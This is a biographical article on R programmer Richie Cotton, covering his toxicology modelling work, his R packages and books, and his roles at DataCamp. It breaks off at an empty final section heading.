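# Richie Cotton: R programmer, author and data evangelist at DataCamp

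## Mathematics and laboratory data analysis before DataCamp

Richie Cotton, who signs his scientific papers Richard J. Cotton, is an English data scientist and the author of two books on the programming language R. Since 2016 he has worked at DataCamp, which sells online courses in data and AI skills. He is its data evangelist and hosts the podcast DataFramed. Before that he had jobs analysing data in chemical safety, debt collection and the study of blood proteins.

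R is a free programming language for statistics and data analysis. Users write scripts of commands to compute averages, fit statistical models or draw charts. The script also records the analysis, so a colleague can rerun it or find mistakes in it. Users extend R with packages, which are bundles of functions and documentation that others can install. CRAN, the main public repository of R packages, archives those that no longer pass its checks. Biologists also have their own repository, Bioconductor. Cotton has released almost 30 packages on CRAN and Bioconductor, according to *Richie Cotton*, a short profile by RStudio, a company that makes software for R users.

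The notice for *The R User Conference 2013* promoted R as the "lingua franca" of data analysis, a fair description for most of the years covered here. Python has since overtaken R, as Cotton said in *Richie Cotton, Senior Data Evangelist, DataCamp*, a Big Valley Marketing podcast interview recorded in June 2026. Much of the account of his early career comes from that interview, which took place up to 25 years after the events.

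### Degrees, a classroom and a first acquaintance with R

Cotton grew up in Teesside, an industrial area in the north-east of England. He told an interviewer that as a teenager he read biographies of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and Paul Erdős and wanted to become one himself. His profile at CRC Press, an academic publisher, lists degrees in mathematics from the University of Warwick (2001) and environmental mathematics from the University of York (2005).

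By his own account, Cotton left Warwick with no plan and became a supply (substitute) teacher at a failing school, though he had never taught before. On his first day, the school gave him the keys to a classroom. His pupils were 14 to 16, and some threw chairs. He recalls explaining things well enough but handling discipline badly. His interviewer said he taught there for eight months. This account comes entirely from the 2026 interview.

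Cotton's start in R is better documented. RStudio dates it to 2004, the year before he finished at York. In a November 2012 post on his blog, 4D Pie Charts, he complained about an elementary mistake he kept making after "eight years of R coding", which agrees with that date. The post appears in *Articles by richierocks*, a dated list of his posts under that username.

### Chemicals in the body

By 2010 Cotton was working at the Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL) in Buxton, Derbyshire, a British government laboratory that studies workplace risks. HSL's specialists in falls helped make the floor of Heathrow's Terminal 5 slip-resistant, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Saving the world one equation at a time* (2015). The same article says HSL employs mathematicians because a model can replace an experiment that would be too expensive, impractical or dangerous. HSL's *Mathematical Modelling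 and Statistics* lists petrochemicals, nuclear power and aerospace among the industries that bought this expertise.

Cotton's main scientific publication from the laboratory is *A workflow for global sensitivity analysis of PBPK models* (2011), which he wrote with McNally and Loizou. A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model is a set of equations that predicts how much of a chemical reaches each part of the body. It treats the body as a handful of compartments, such as the liver, fat and bladder, joined by the bloodstream. Each compartment has an equation for how fast the amount of chemical in it changes, which equals the rate at which the blood brings the chemical in minus the rate at which the blood carries it out and the organ breaks it down or excretes it. A computer solves the equations together and produces a curve of concentration over time.

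Toxicologists want such models because most chemicals in commerce have had little or no safety testing, and animal tests are slow and expensive. They can test cells in a dish instead, but they must then work out what dose in a living person corresponds to the dose in the dish. A PBPK model can do that conversion, but it needs dozens of inputs, such as organ masses, blood flows and the speed of liver enzymes, and many of them are hard to measure. Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the prediction enough to be worth measuring carefully.

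Most published studies of PBPK models had done this one input at a time, typically by changing a single value by 1% and holding everything else fixed. McNally, Cotton and Loizou argued that the shortcut misleads. Inputs in a body depend on each other (a heavier person has heavier organs), enzymes saturate at high doses, and the plausible range of an input is usually much wider than 1%. They proposed a method that varies all the inputs together over their realistic ranges, in five steps:

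1. Screen every input with the Morris test. It measures the local effect of each input at many points across the possible values and averages the results. A high average marks an influential input, and a large spread marks one that interacts with others or acts non-linearly.
2. Keep the most influential inputs. For a model with 19 to 25 of them, the authors suggest dropping about ten.
3. Choose the times after exposure at which the output still varies appreciably. Once the chemical has nearly left the body, the sensitivity figures mostly reflect numerical noise.
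4. Run a slower method, the extended Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (eFAST), on the inputs that remain. It divides the variance of the model's output among them.
5. Draw the result as a "Lowry plot".

There are two tests because one is much faster than the other. On a desktop computer, the Morris test took about 8 seconds for a model with 19 inputs, while eFAST took about 13 hours for each output. Adding a kidney and a brain to the model raised the number of inputs to 25, and eFAST then took 72 hours.

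Their worked example was m-xylene, an industrial solvent. HSL had exposed volunteers, in groups of four, to the vapour at a target of 40 parts per million for four hours in a sealed 8-cubic-metre room, then taken blood and urine samples. The model tracked m-xylene in venous blood and its main breakdown product in urine. To check whether the quick screen was reliable, the researchers ran eFAST on all 19 inputs, not only those the screen had kept. The two rankings agreed well when both tests were applied to the same time point. For blood at three hours, they differed on which of two inputs belonged in the top ten, but those inputs accounted for just 2.3% and 0.3% of the variance. For urine, the rankings differed at every time point, again over inputs that had little effect.

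### Reading a Lowry plot

Cotton had presented the plot five months before the paper, in 4D Pie Charts' *Introducing the Lowry Plot* (2011), a post that the richierocks list dates to 11 January. He had searched the literature for a good way to display sensitivity results and found pie charts, which he rejected, and bar charts, which he found boring. He tried three separate charts, then a stacked one, but neither answered what he considered the real question of how few inputs a modeller can keep and still account for a given share of the variance. He solved this by laying a rising ribbon over a stacked bar chart. The result reminded him of a smoke stack, so he named it after L. S. Lowry, the Lancashire painter of industrial scenes. Because the post is written in the first person and includes the R code, the plot is the only part of the joint paper that a document from the time ties to Cotton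 personally.

Each bar in the chart stands for one input, with the largest on the left. The dark part of the bar is the input's main effect, the share of the variance that it accounts for alone. The light part is its interactions with other inputs, and the two together make its total effect. The ribbon above the bars gives the running total, and it has a width because the interactions make an exact figure impossible. Write S for the main effects in descending order and T for the corresponding total effects, with n inputs in all. The first k inputs then account for

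- at least S₁ + … + Sₖ
- at most the smaller of T₁ + … + Tₖ and 1 − (Sₖ₊₁ + … + Sₙ).

The sum of total effects is too high an upper bound because it counts an interaction between two inputs once for each of them. The other upper bound corrects this by excluding whatever the omitted inputs account for on their own, which cannot be due to the inputs the modeller kept.

In the data from Cotton's post, the four largest main effects are 52.5%, 11.9%, 10.3% and 9.9%, which add up to 84.6%. The total effects of the same four inputs add up to 94.7%, but the other 15 inputs have main effects totalling 9.8%, so the upper limit is about 90.2%. Cotton therefore concludes that four inputs account for between 85% and 90% of the variance. Guaranteeing at least 90% takes six inputs, because the lower edge of the ribbon doesn't reach 90% until the sixth.

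In the paper's plot for m-xylene in blood three hours after the start of exposure, the inputs up to and including body mass account for roughly 94 to 98% of the variance. The lower bound passes 90% slightly earlier in the order, at the yield of microsomal protein (the enzyme-bearing material in a gram of liver). The ten largest inputs together account for 95 to 99% at three hours and 90 to 98% at five. The order changes with time, with blood flow to the slowly supplied tissues rising from less than 1% of the variance at three hours to 15.3% at five. For the urine measurement, the rate of urine production and the concentration of creatinine, a normal waste product, together account for about 80 to 85% of the variance at both of the times plotted.

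McNally, Cotton and Loizou repeated the analysis at 200 and 500 parts per million. Interactions mattered more at these higher doses, but the least important inputs stayed much the same, which a modeller needs to know before dropping them. They acknowledged that they had assumed every value within an input's range was equally likely, and that a more realistic distribution would have changed some of the results slightly. Toxicologists can use such a ranking to decide what to measure more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the model's equations are correct.

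The authors wanted biologists and regulators to be able to use the method without much mathematics, which fits Cotton's other work at HSL. In July 2012 he wrote that he often built graphical interfaces in R, because buttons and menus let non-technical people use a statistical model while limiting the damage they can do. He was also curious about laboratory work, and in October 2010 he temporarily swapped jobs with a chemist, which he described in the 4D Pie Charts post *Trading secrets*. He had tended to think of the numbers he received as either right or wrong, but running the mass spectrometer taught him that the reality was subtler.

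### Damned Liars and debt collection

Cotton had left HSL by 14 November 2012, when he wrote on his blog that the laboratory was advertising his old job at a higher pay grade. In 2026 he said he left because of government cutbacks after the 2008 financial crash. He set up as a consultant under the name Damned Liars, a reference to the phrase "lies, damned lies and statistics". An early author biography on the bookseller wristers.nl's page *Richard Cotton* confirms that he ran "The Damned Liars statistics consultancy".

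The business did only moderately well. Cotton recalls that he quickly found a few clients, did research projects and some teaching for them, and believed he was a "genius data scientist". Companies were harder to persuade, he thinks because he had a research scientist's background and no business experience. He had also agreed to write a book, *Learning R*, and found that he could not comfortably do both.

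He therefore took a steady job as a data scientist in debt collection. O'Reilly's later author biography, *Richie Cotton*, lists the field among his areas of experience, as do CRC Press and RStudio, but the only account of why he entered it is in the interview, where he did not name his employer. Statistics had many uses in the industry. TDX Group (2014), a company in the field, described on its blog how it used scorecards and grouped debtors by type so that collection agencies could adapt their approach to the customer.

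### Blood proteins in Qatar

At the end of 2013 Cotton was living in Nottingham and looking for work again. As he tells it, most data science jobs were in London, which he thought too big, so he widened his search and found one in Qatar. He joined the Proteomics Core at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, the Doha branch of Cornell University's medical school. The group specialised in the large-scale measurement of proteins in biological samples. CRC Press describes his job in that period as data analysis and programming support for biologists.

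*readat* (Cotton and Graumann, 2016) describes software that came out of that support. The group used SOMAscan, a test from the American company SomaLogic that measures more than 1,300 proteins in a single blood sample. The test relies on aptamers, short synthetic strands of genetic material that each stick to a particular protein. The laboratory washes away whatever has not stuck and counts the strands that remain.

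SomaLogic delivered the results in its own text format, ADAT, which R could not easily import. R's usual functions for reading text files expect a single table with column names at the top. An ADAT file starts with a checksum, a string of characters used to check whether the file has been damaged, followed by notes on the experiment, lists of the fields that describe the proteins and the samples, and finally the measurements. SomaLogic sold software that could read these files, but there was no free alternative.

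The readat package loads the measurements as a table, keeps the other information attached to it, and by default leaves out any reagent that failed SomaLogic's quality checks. It can also rearrange the table for R's charting packages or convert it for use with Bioconductor. Cotton and Graumann demonstrated it on samples from 20 American adults by looking for the proteins that differed most between the sexes. They found two reproductive hormones that were higher in women and prostate-specific antigen, which was higher in men. These differences were already known, so finding them suggested that the file had loaded correctly. The package depends on assertive, which Cotton had written earlier to check the inputs to R code.

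*Connecting genetic risk to disease end points through the human blood plasma proteome* (Suhre, Arnold and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger project that was also based on SOMAscan. The researchers searched the human genome for one-letter differences associated with higher or lower levels of some protein in the blood. Earlier research had linked many such variants to diseases without showing how they act, and a protein whose level changes with the variant is a clue to the mechanism.

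The team took blood samples from 1,000 people in the Augsburg region of southern Germany, of which 997 were usable, and tested 509,946 variants against 1,124 proteins. With some 573 million comparisons, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would produce millions of false positives by chance alone. The team therefore divided that threshold by the number of comparisons and accepted only results with a p-value below 8.72 × 10⁻¹¹. They found 539 associations, involving 284 proteins.

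They then tried to repeat the findings in 338 people in Qatar, mostly of Arab, South Asian and Filipino descent. Of the 462 associations they could test there, 234 (about half) held up under a similarly strict threshold. The small size of the Qatari group probably explains much of the shortfall. Among the 208 associations strong enough to detect reliably in a group of that size, 171 (82%) held up.

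In 148 of the original 539 cases, the variant lay far from the gene for the protein, often on another chromosome. These cases interested Suhre and colleagues most because they point to biological connections that the positions of the genes don't reveal. Three variants in one small region together explained 61% of the variation in haemopexin, a protein that clears a harmful by-product of red blood cells and whose own gene lies on a different chromosome. Of all the locations, 57 overlapped with known genetic risks for 42 diseases and related conditions. Suhre and colleagues cautioned that a shared location can have other causes, and that a variant that changes a protein's shape may weaken the aptamer's binding, which would look like a change in the amount of protein. They judged that the long-distance associations were not affected by this error.

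Cotton is fourth among the study's 24 authors, and Graumann, his co-author on readat, is last. The Proteomics Core measured the Qatari samples, and the authors used R to organise and plot the data and for part of the statistics. Given his job at the time, Cotton's contribution was most likely this data handling and analysis. The ideas about disease came from a large team of geneticists and biologists.

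He also first organised other R users in Qatar. In September 2015, after Microsoft had announced funding for R user groups, he asked in 4D Pie Charts' *Qatar R User Group* for anyone near Doha to get in touch (date from the richierocks list). 4D Pie Charts (2016) announced the first meeting of the group, DohaR, for 26 May 2016 in Education City, the campus district of Doha. Cotton was to speak about assertive, and two more speakers were still needed. He did not stay long to run the group. He recalls that a fall in the price of gas had cut into Qatar's research funding, and that he could see his job would not last and was already looking for the next one, which he found at DataCamp.

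## R packages and the books Learning R and Testing R Code

Cotton published his first blog post about R, *Oh (de)bugger!*, on the blog 4D Pie Charts on 26 August 2010. That day R had passed MATLAB, a commercial rival, in the number of questions on the programmers' help site Stack Overflow. The post is about finding mistakes in code. When R stops with an error message, it shows where the problem is. Cotton thought mistakes were harder to find when the code runs to the end and gives a wrong answer. He later wrote a package, assertive, and a book, *Testing R Code*, both largely about preventing such wrong answers.

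### Debugging, plots and the quirks of R

The first post explains two of R's standard tools. `traceback` lists the chain of function calls that led to an error, and `browser` pauses the code so that the programmer can inspect its values. `browser` helps less when the bad value came from a function further up the chain. Eight days later, in 4D Pie Charts' *Oh (de)bugger! Part II* (2010), Cotton shared his own function, which prints every call in the chain along with the variables each one had created. He named it `bugger`, after the word he thought people most often use when things go wrong.

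Many of the early posts are about charts. In the autumn of 2010, according to the richierocks list, he redrew a classic set of barley data from 1934 and the results of a workplace happiness questionnaire, whose original chart had a pointless 3D effect and badly chosen colours.

Other posts discuss oddities in the language. In 4D Pie Charts' *When 1 * x != x*, Cotton describes an exception in R to the rule that multiplying a number by 1 leaves it unchanged. If a complex number has an infinite real part and an imaginary part of zero, multiplying it by 1 turns the imaginary part into "not a number", because the standard formula includes infinity times zero, which has no defined value. He reported this as a bug, and the statistician Brian Ripley explained the cause to him. Python and Ruby gave the same answer as R, while MATLAB and Wolfram Alpha gave plain infinity. Cotton thought plain infinity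 made more mathematical sense, but suspected that changing the arithmetic for one odd case would confuse more people than it helped. He advised programmers to add a check wherever the problem might arise.

He also answered many questions on Stack Overflow. In November 2014, after yet another question there about `paste`, a function that joins pieces of text, he found the examples in R's help page poor and wrote better ones. Martin Maechler, one of R's maintainers, had added them to R by 24 December, according to the richierocks list. In February 2015 he put three smaller packages on CRAN: pathological, for working with file paths; rebus, for writing text-search patterns in a readable form; and runittotestthat, which converts tests from one testing package to another. His online writing later helped him get his job at DataCamp.

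### Learning R

Cotton told Big Valley Marketing in 2026 that he wrote his first book by accident. He had been sending John Verzani, a professor at the City University of New York, bug reports about software Verzani had written. The software was probably gWidgets, Verzani's toolkit for building graphical interfaces in R, which Cotton had blogged about in October 2010. Verzani found the questions insightful and suggested they write a book together. They pitched *Learning R* to the technology publisher O'Reilly, which accepted it. As soon as they had signed, Verzani said he was busy and asked Cotton to write it alone.

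That story comes from Cotton's own recollection, but his blog posts are consistent with the later part of it. According to the richierocks list, he wrote "I'm writing a book on R for O'Reilly" on 30 October 2012 and asked readers for interesting datasets, promising a mention in return. By 24 April 2013 the deadline was close, and he described himself as being in "full procrastination mode", having spent the evening writing an interpreter for a deliberately awkward programming language.

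O'Reilly published the book in September 2013. *Learning R* (Cotton, 2013) opens with a complaint about other books on the language, many of which concentrate on calculating statistics and fitting models. Cotton argues that this leaves out much of an analyst's work. Outside cutting-edge research the statistical techniques are often routine, and the modelling may not be the largest part of the task. He sets out the whole job in five steps:

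1. Retrieve some data.
2. Clean it.
3. Explore and visualise it.
4. Model it and make predictions.
5. Present or publish the results.

The results at any stage may raise new questions and send the analyst back for more data.

The book's plan follows from this argument. The first 11 of its 17 chapters teach the language, starting with R as a scientific calculator and going on to tables of data, functions, text, loops, packages and dates. The next four chapters match the first four steps in order: getting data, cleaning and transforming it, exploring and visualising it, and modelling it. Modelling shares its single chapter with probability distributions. The last two chapters are about programming and making packages.

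Cotton wrote for people with little or no programming experience. Each chapter contains a quiz on its material and ends with exercises, most of which involve writing R code.

When an O'Reilly sale halved the price of *Learning R* in September 2013, Cotton told his readers to "Buy two copies!" in 4D Pie Charts' *O'Reilly R ebooks half price* (2013). In the 2026 interview, he called the book a big hit but said that everything in it was now completely out of date and that people should stop buying it. It still sold about ten copies a month and earned him roughly $50 in royalties.

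He may be too hard on the first half, since the basic parts of a programming language usually change slowly. The chapters on importing, cleaning and plotting data are more likely to be out of date, because analysts often do those jobs with add-on packages. According to the preface, there were over 4,000 packages and the number was growing by about 25% a year, fast enough to double in just over three years. A reader starting the book today would have to check which of its tools people still use.

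### The assertive packages

Cotton had released assertive more than a year before the book came out, announcing it on 30 May 2012 in 4D Pie Charts' *Be assertive!* as a package for writing robust code. R is very flexible about what a variable can contain, so it is easy to pass a function the wrong kind of data. The person who writes a function may know that it needs a list of non-negative sales totals, but the person using it may not. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false, ideally with a message the user can understand.

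Most functions in assertive come in pairs. The `is_` function returns true or false, and attaches the cause if the result is false. `is_a_number("a")` is false because "a" is text. `is_a_number(1:10)` is also false, because `1:10` is ten numbers rather than one. The matching `assert_` function runs the same check, does nothing if the result is true and stops the program if it is false.

A programmer checking several values can require all of them to pass or at least one. RDocumentation's *assertive* gives the example of 1, 0, −1 and a missing value. `assert_any_are_positive` accepts them because 1 is positive. `assert_all_are_positive` stops and lists the position and cause of each of the three failures. Two values are too low and one is missing. R already had a general command for this, `stopifnot`, and Cotton presented his functions as more specific versions that make code easier to read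 and errors easier to understand.

In July 2011 Cotton complained on his blog that R had no function for testing whether a variable name was valid, and `is_valid_variable_name` later became part of assertive. He added a check for UK postcodes while working with customer data. Other checks cover credit card numbers, British car number plates and honorifics.

By the summer of 2015, assertive had so many functions that new users could struggle to find the ones they needed. Cotton gave a tutorial on testing that year at useR!, the main conference for R users, and 4D Pie Charts' *New version of assertive and answers to tutorial exercises* calls the tutorial a great way to get feedback on his code. One complaint was that assertions slow down simulations, which may call the same function millions of times. He also learned of two rival packages.

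In *The state of assertions in R*, on 4D Pie Charts, Cotton wrote that R had four assertion packages, which he thought was too many. Besides his own package, assertive, there were assertthat, by the prolific R developer Hadley Wickham; assertr, by Tony Fischetti; and ensurer, by Stefan Bache. Cotton spoke to all three authors. Wickham had other priorities and did not plan to develop assertthat further. Fischetti planned to rebuild assertr on top of assertive. Bache wanted to keep ensurer separate because he had designed it to be light and elegant. Cotton agreed, since he had accepted some bulk in assertive in exchange for clear code and error messages.

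To deal with assertive's bulk, Cotton divided it in October 2015 into 15 smaller packages, each for one kind of check, such as numbers, dates or files (4D Pie Charts, *Big package update*, 2015). A developer who needed only the checks on numbers could use assertive.numbers by itself. The original package stayed on CRAN with no functions of its own, and loading it gave the user everything in the other 15.

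### Two kinds of test in one function

Assertions are a form of run-time testing. They run whenever someone uses the program and catch bad input from the user. Programmers run development-time tests while writing the code, to catch their own mistakes. The usual R package for development-time testing is Wickham's testthat, which Cotton recommended in the documentation for assertive.

A short function that calculates the geometric mean can illustrate the difference. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, and analysts normally use it only for positive numbers.

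```r
geometric_mean <- function(x) {
  assert_is_numeric(x)
  assert_all_are_positive(x)
  prod(x)^(1 / length(x))
}

test_that("the geometric mean of 1, 10 and 100 is 10", {
  expect_equal(geometric_mean(c(1, 10, 100)), 10)
})
```

If a user entered −2 and −8, the function without the assertions would multiply them to get 16, take the square root and return 4, which looks like a valid answer. With the assertions, the program stops and reports that both values are too low. The testthat check would not catch this error because it runs only when the programmer runs it, and it uses the programmer's own numbers.

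If the programmer uses the ordinary mean by mistake, the assertions still pass, because 1, 10 and 100 are all positive. The testthat check fails, because the function returns 37 instead of the correct answer, 10.

Some mistakes get past both. If the programmer had always taken a cube root, however many numbers there were, the function would still return 10 for the three numbers in the test. But for 2 and 8 it would return about 2.5, when the answer should be 4. Another test with a different number of inputs would catch this, but programmers have to think of such cases themselves.

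### Testing R Code

Cotton's second book, *Testing R Code* (Cotton, 2017), teaches both kinds of testing. Chapman & Hall/CRC, an academic imprint, published it in January 2017, though some listings name O'Reilly. It is much shorter than *Learning R*, at 178 pages compared with nearly 400.

Chapter 1 introduces testing, Chapter 2 covers run-time testing with assertive, and Chapter 3 covers development-time testing with testthat. Chapter 4 is about writing code that is easy to test. Its two main rules are to avoid repeating code and to keep it simple, and Cotton demonstrates them with a case study. Chapter 5 explains how to build tests into an R package and gives some background on version control (software that records every change to the code) and on submitting a package to CRAN.

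Chapter 6 covers code that is awkward to test, such as code that draws charts, queries a database, writes files or calls faster routines written in C++. Chapter 7 shows readers how to write their own assertions for assertive and checks for testthat, since no package can cover every condition. Answers to the exercises are at the back.

The fullest review is *Testing R Code* (2018), by Daniel Grose of Lancaster University, in the *Journal of Statistical Software*. Grose tried most of the exercises and found them instructive. Grose thought the chapters on assertive and testthat were valuable enough on their own, and was surprised at how quickly the methods became part of everyday work. Before reading the section on C++, Grose had been testing C++ code, R code and packages separately, and reported saving considerable time by combining them. Grose's complaints were minor and concerned a few typographical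 errors and a table of contents whose numbering did not match the book.

Revolutions' *Book Review* was also favourable. Revolutions was a blog about R, and its regular writer, David Smith, almost certainly wrote the review. The reviewer recommends the book to data analysts as well as package developers, arguing that a misplaced parenthesis can ruin an analysis as thoroughly as bad data, and praises the advice on writing error messages that help users recover. Both reviewers found testing a dry subject and liked Cotton's light treatment of it, including, for the Revolutions reviewer, the often amusing footnotes.

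Christian Robert, a French statistician, was disappointed by *Testing R Code*. He wrote on his blog, in Xi'an's Og's *testing R code [book review]* (2017), that he had ordered the book as soon as he saw the title, expecting a guide to debugging. He put its length at about 130 pages without the appendices and answers, with code and output taking up a good part of them. He conceded that he was "a poorly qualified reader" for this type of book and might have misunderstood the word "testing".

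Robert's review wrongly credits Wickham with both packages. Cotton wrote assertive, and its manual, *Readable Check Functions to Ensure Code Integrity* (Cotton, 2020), lists him as the only author. Robert may have been thinking of Wickham's similarly named assertthat.

Robert does raise a real difficulty, though. To test whether code gives the right result, a programmer must already know the right result, at least in some typical cases. That is easy for a geometric mean but much harder for a new statistical method, where nobody may know the answer in advance. Grose mentioned a related limit, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Grose's review deserves more weight on how useful the book is, because Grose is a programmer who did the exercises and adopted the methods. Robert's review is a fair warning to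 anyone who wants help finding an existing bug.

### The packages since 2023

The book has aged badly in one respect. On 24 October 2023 CRAN (2023) archived assertive.properties, one of the 15 component packages, because nobody had fixed problems that CRAN's checks had found. The same day, CRAN also archived assertive.strings because it relied on assertive.properties, and then assertive.data because it relied on assertive.strings.

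CRAN has also archived the main package, assertive, most likely because it could not work without assertive.properties. CRAN removed an unrelated package, rdrop2, on the same date because it "requires archived package 'assertive'". Cotton had last released a new version of assertive in August 2020.

The normal installation command for assertive no longer works for readers following the book today. The old versions remain in CRAN's archive, and the source code is on GitHub in a read-only copy, CRAN's *assertive*, which has a badge that still reads "being actively developed". Readers can install the archived components one by one, starting with those that the others need, but they may not work with a current version of R.

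This affects chapter 2 most, along with the part of chapter 7 on writing new assertions. The chapters on testthat and on writing simpler code don't depend on assertive, and the idea of checking a user's input carries over to other tools. One is assertr, whose author had once planned to build on assertive. *assertr* (Fischetti, 2023), released a month after assertive was archived, does not list assertive among its required packages. It is mainly for checking tables of data. For a single function, R's built-in `stopifnot` is often enough. In the geometric mean example, `stopifnot(is.numeric(x), all(x > 0))` can replace both assertions, although its error message won't list which values failed.

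## Work at DataCamp in curriculum, client training and evangelism

DataCamp students take courses in a web browser, where they watch short videos, type code and get immediate automated feedback. The first chapter of a course is typically free, and the rest requires a paid subscription. The company also sells staff training to businesses, and more recently it has added in-person teaching.

When DataCamp started in 2013, most of its customers were data scientists and others who already worked with data. Cotton told Big Valley Marketing in 2026 that the company gradually moved on to people who used data only casually. After ChatGPT appeared, people in every kind of job wanted to know about AI, and the audience grew much faster. He put the total at "close to 20 million users". A DataCamp job advert, probably a little older, lists more than 17 million learners and over 6,000 companies. Neither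 figure is broken down into people who pay, people who still use the site and people who once tried a free chapter.

### A rejected application

Cotton was still in Qatar, expecting to lose his job, when he met Hadley Wickham, who wrote testthat, at a conference. Wickham told him about DataCamp and suggested that he teach a course there. Cotton thought this might make him a little better known. When he looked into it, he saw the company wanted someone to manage its R curriculum, and he applied.

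He heard nothing for a few weeks. He decided that an administrative mistake was more likely than a rejection, so he emailed the careers address. He wrote that he was sure DataCamp was still considering him, and that they could discuss his application at an upcoming conference he would be attending. The human resources department had rejected him outright, but the chief executive, Jonathan Cornelissen, also received the email. Cornelissen recognised the name because he had learned R from Cotton's writing online, and Cotton got the job.

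The story has no second source. Half Stack Data Science's *The market view of data education* (2024), the notes to another podcast interview, confirms only that Cotton joined DataCamp in 2016. His interviewer in 2026 gave some of the credit to *Learning R*, but Cotton's blog and Stack Overflow answers are more likely to deserve it, because the book came out in September 2013 and Cornelissen had probably learned R before he helped found DataCamp that year.

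DataCamp was then based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A few weeks after Cotton arrived, just after he had bought furniture, it announced a move to New York. He had avoided London because of its size and expected the move to be a disaster, but he says he now complains about slow tourists and has opinions about bagels.

### Managing other people's courses

DataCamp decided early on to hire outside instructors, such as academics, data scientists in industry and open-source developers. They work part-time on contract and earn a royalty for each student who completes a course. This let the company build courses quickly, but the instructors taught in very different ways. DataCamp therefore employed a content team to make the courses consistent, according to its undated post on how it creates its material.

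In that team, a curriculum lead decides which courses to commission in one area, such as R or spreadsheets. The lead plans each course in detail with its instructor, teaches the instructor to use the company's authoring tools and enforces deadlines. A lead typically does this for 15 to 20 courses at once. A content developer then takes over each course, reviews the text and code, and directs the filming. Cotton's first job, managing the R curriculum, was probably like a curriculum lead's, although the team may have grown between when he joined and when the post was written.

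By the time of the post, Cotton was Head of Content Quality. His team looked after courses that students were already taking. It used students' feedback and performance to find weaknesses, then worked with the instructors to fix them. It also wrote automated tests that check submitted code and return a message about what is wrong with it. If an exercise asks for the mean and the student calculates the median, a message pointing out the mix-up is much more useful than "incorrect". Cotton had already spent years working on useful error messages in assertive.

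Four college teachers described the same process from the instructor's side in *Teaching Introductory Statistics with DataCamp*, a journal article. In autumn 2016 they agreed to create a sequence of eight courses in R. DataCamp's dashboard impressed them because it showed where students became confused and began asking for hints, which is hard to see in a classroom. But they did not always agree with DataCamp's interpretation of the data or with the changes it recommended. They also lost some control once the courses were live, and DataCamp later split their sequence in two. All four were glad to have created the courses, though none was eager to do it again.

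### How his own courses teach

Cotton also taught courses himself, on subjects ranging from spreadsheets to machine learning on very large datasets. *Intermediate Spreadsheets* requires no programming. According to its listing on Careervira, a course-comparison site, students learn about numeric, logical and missing data and the types of error a spreadsheet can produce. They practise on data about world records for the 100-metre sprint, asteroids that have passed close to the Earth, benefit claims and butterflies.

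One of Cotton's more technical courses is *Introduction to Spark in R using sparklyr*, which DataCamp's *New Course* announced as the company's first course on using Spark from R. Spark is software for analysing huge datasets quickly by spreading the work over a cluster of computers, while R is better suited to writing readable analysis code. The sparklyr package lets analysts write familiar R commands that Spark then carries out. Cotton taught both those commands and Spark's own, along with some machine learning.

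His *Introduction to Regression in R* shows the method most clearly. Regression estimates how one quantity changes with another. The course has four chapters:

1. Draw and fit a straight-line model.
2. Use it to make predictions, and interpret its coefficients (the numbers that define the line).
3. Assess how good the model is.
4. Do the same again with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

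An early example in Cotton's course *Introduction to Regression in R* plots Swedish motor insurance data, with the number of claims on the x-axis and the total payment in kronor on the y-axis. Cotton first uses R to draw the points and add a trend line, setting `method = "lm"` to fit a linear model and `se = FALSE` to omit the shaded band that would show the uncertainty. He waits until the next lesson, after students have practised, to explain that an intercept and a slope define any straight line. The intercept is the value of y when x is zero, and the slope is the amount y increases when x goes up by one. With an intercept of 20,000 kronor and a slope of 3,500, for example, the line would predict a total payment of 55,000 kronor for ten claims.

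Students have therefore seen and drawn a regression line before they learn the vocabulary for it. The last chapter also takes less effort, because students already know the steps of fitting, predicting and assessing when they reach the harder model. Cotton explained the principle behind such planning in a November 2023 interview on Chief Evangelist, a podcast for people with that job. He said a teacher should start from the audience's background, what they already know and what they want to be able to do afterwards, and described this as "just empathy, really".

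DataCamp's format limits how instructors can teach. A typical course has 45 to 60 exercises and takes about four hours. Videos last about four minutes at most, and DataCamp advises instructors to spend much of that time on code. The four college teachers were used to spending 10 to 20 minutes on a difficult idea. They also missed physical demonstrations, such as one in which each team of students gets a bag of 20 slips of paper, each with the rent of a Manhattan apartment on it. The team draws a slip, notes the rent and puts the slip back, 20 times in all, then marks the median on the board. The spread of the marks shows how much an estimate from such a small sample can vary. On DataCamp the teachers could only explain the demonstration and show pictures of it.

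They did see advantages, because students can pause or replay a video and find out at once whether their code works. But students cannot ask a question on the site, and its hints are the same for everyone. The four remained convinced that students learn far more in a classroom. They did not test this, and they have an interest in believing it because they teach at private colleges where attendance costs about $71,000 a year. But they also earn royalties from the courses they were criticising.

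### Ten courses and 700,000 learners

According to notes from Half Stack Data Science, more than 700,000 learners had taken Cotton's ten courses by March 2024, and "millions of learners" had taken the more than 50 courses he had worked on with other instructors. His own courses, which include lessons on regression and spreadsheets, averaged about 70,000 learners each.

The figure is an uncertain measure of reach. It is unclear from the notes whether "taken" means started or finished, or whether someone who took three of the courses counts once or three times. If "taken" means started, the total includes people who watched the first free video and left. The number of people who finish would be more informative, and DataCamp must know it, since it pays royalties on completions.

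Completing a course doesn't show that a student learned the material, because students can rely on hints to reach the end. The college teachers pointed out that students can't explain an idea in their own words when answering multiple-choice questions, and that the coding exercises don't typically test intuitive understanding. To find out what a course taught, a researcher would have to test students before and after it, preferably on a new problem with no hints, and compare them with similar people who had not taken it.

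### Advising business clients

Cotton later moved from courses to the commercial side of the company. On Chief Evangelist, he described going from curriculum and course creation to presales engineering and work as a solutions architect. Presales engineers answer technical questions from companies still deciding whether to buy. O'Reilly's author biography gives his title from this period as Learning Solutions Architect, while Careervira lists both that title and "Curriculum Architect". None of these sources gives a date for the move.

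The learning solutions team helped businesses choose training programmes that would work for their staff. It worked closely with DataCamp's sales staff and with customer success, the department that looks after existing clients. A bank whose analysts want to move from spreadsheets to R needs different courses from a retailer whose managers only read charts. Cotton had helped to build the catalogue, so he was well placed to say which parts of it a client needed. DataCamp's more recent advert for the position describes a technical trainer who teaches clients' staff live, either online or at their offices. Cotton's job may not have included this.

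### The evangelist's job

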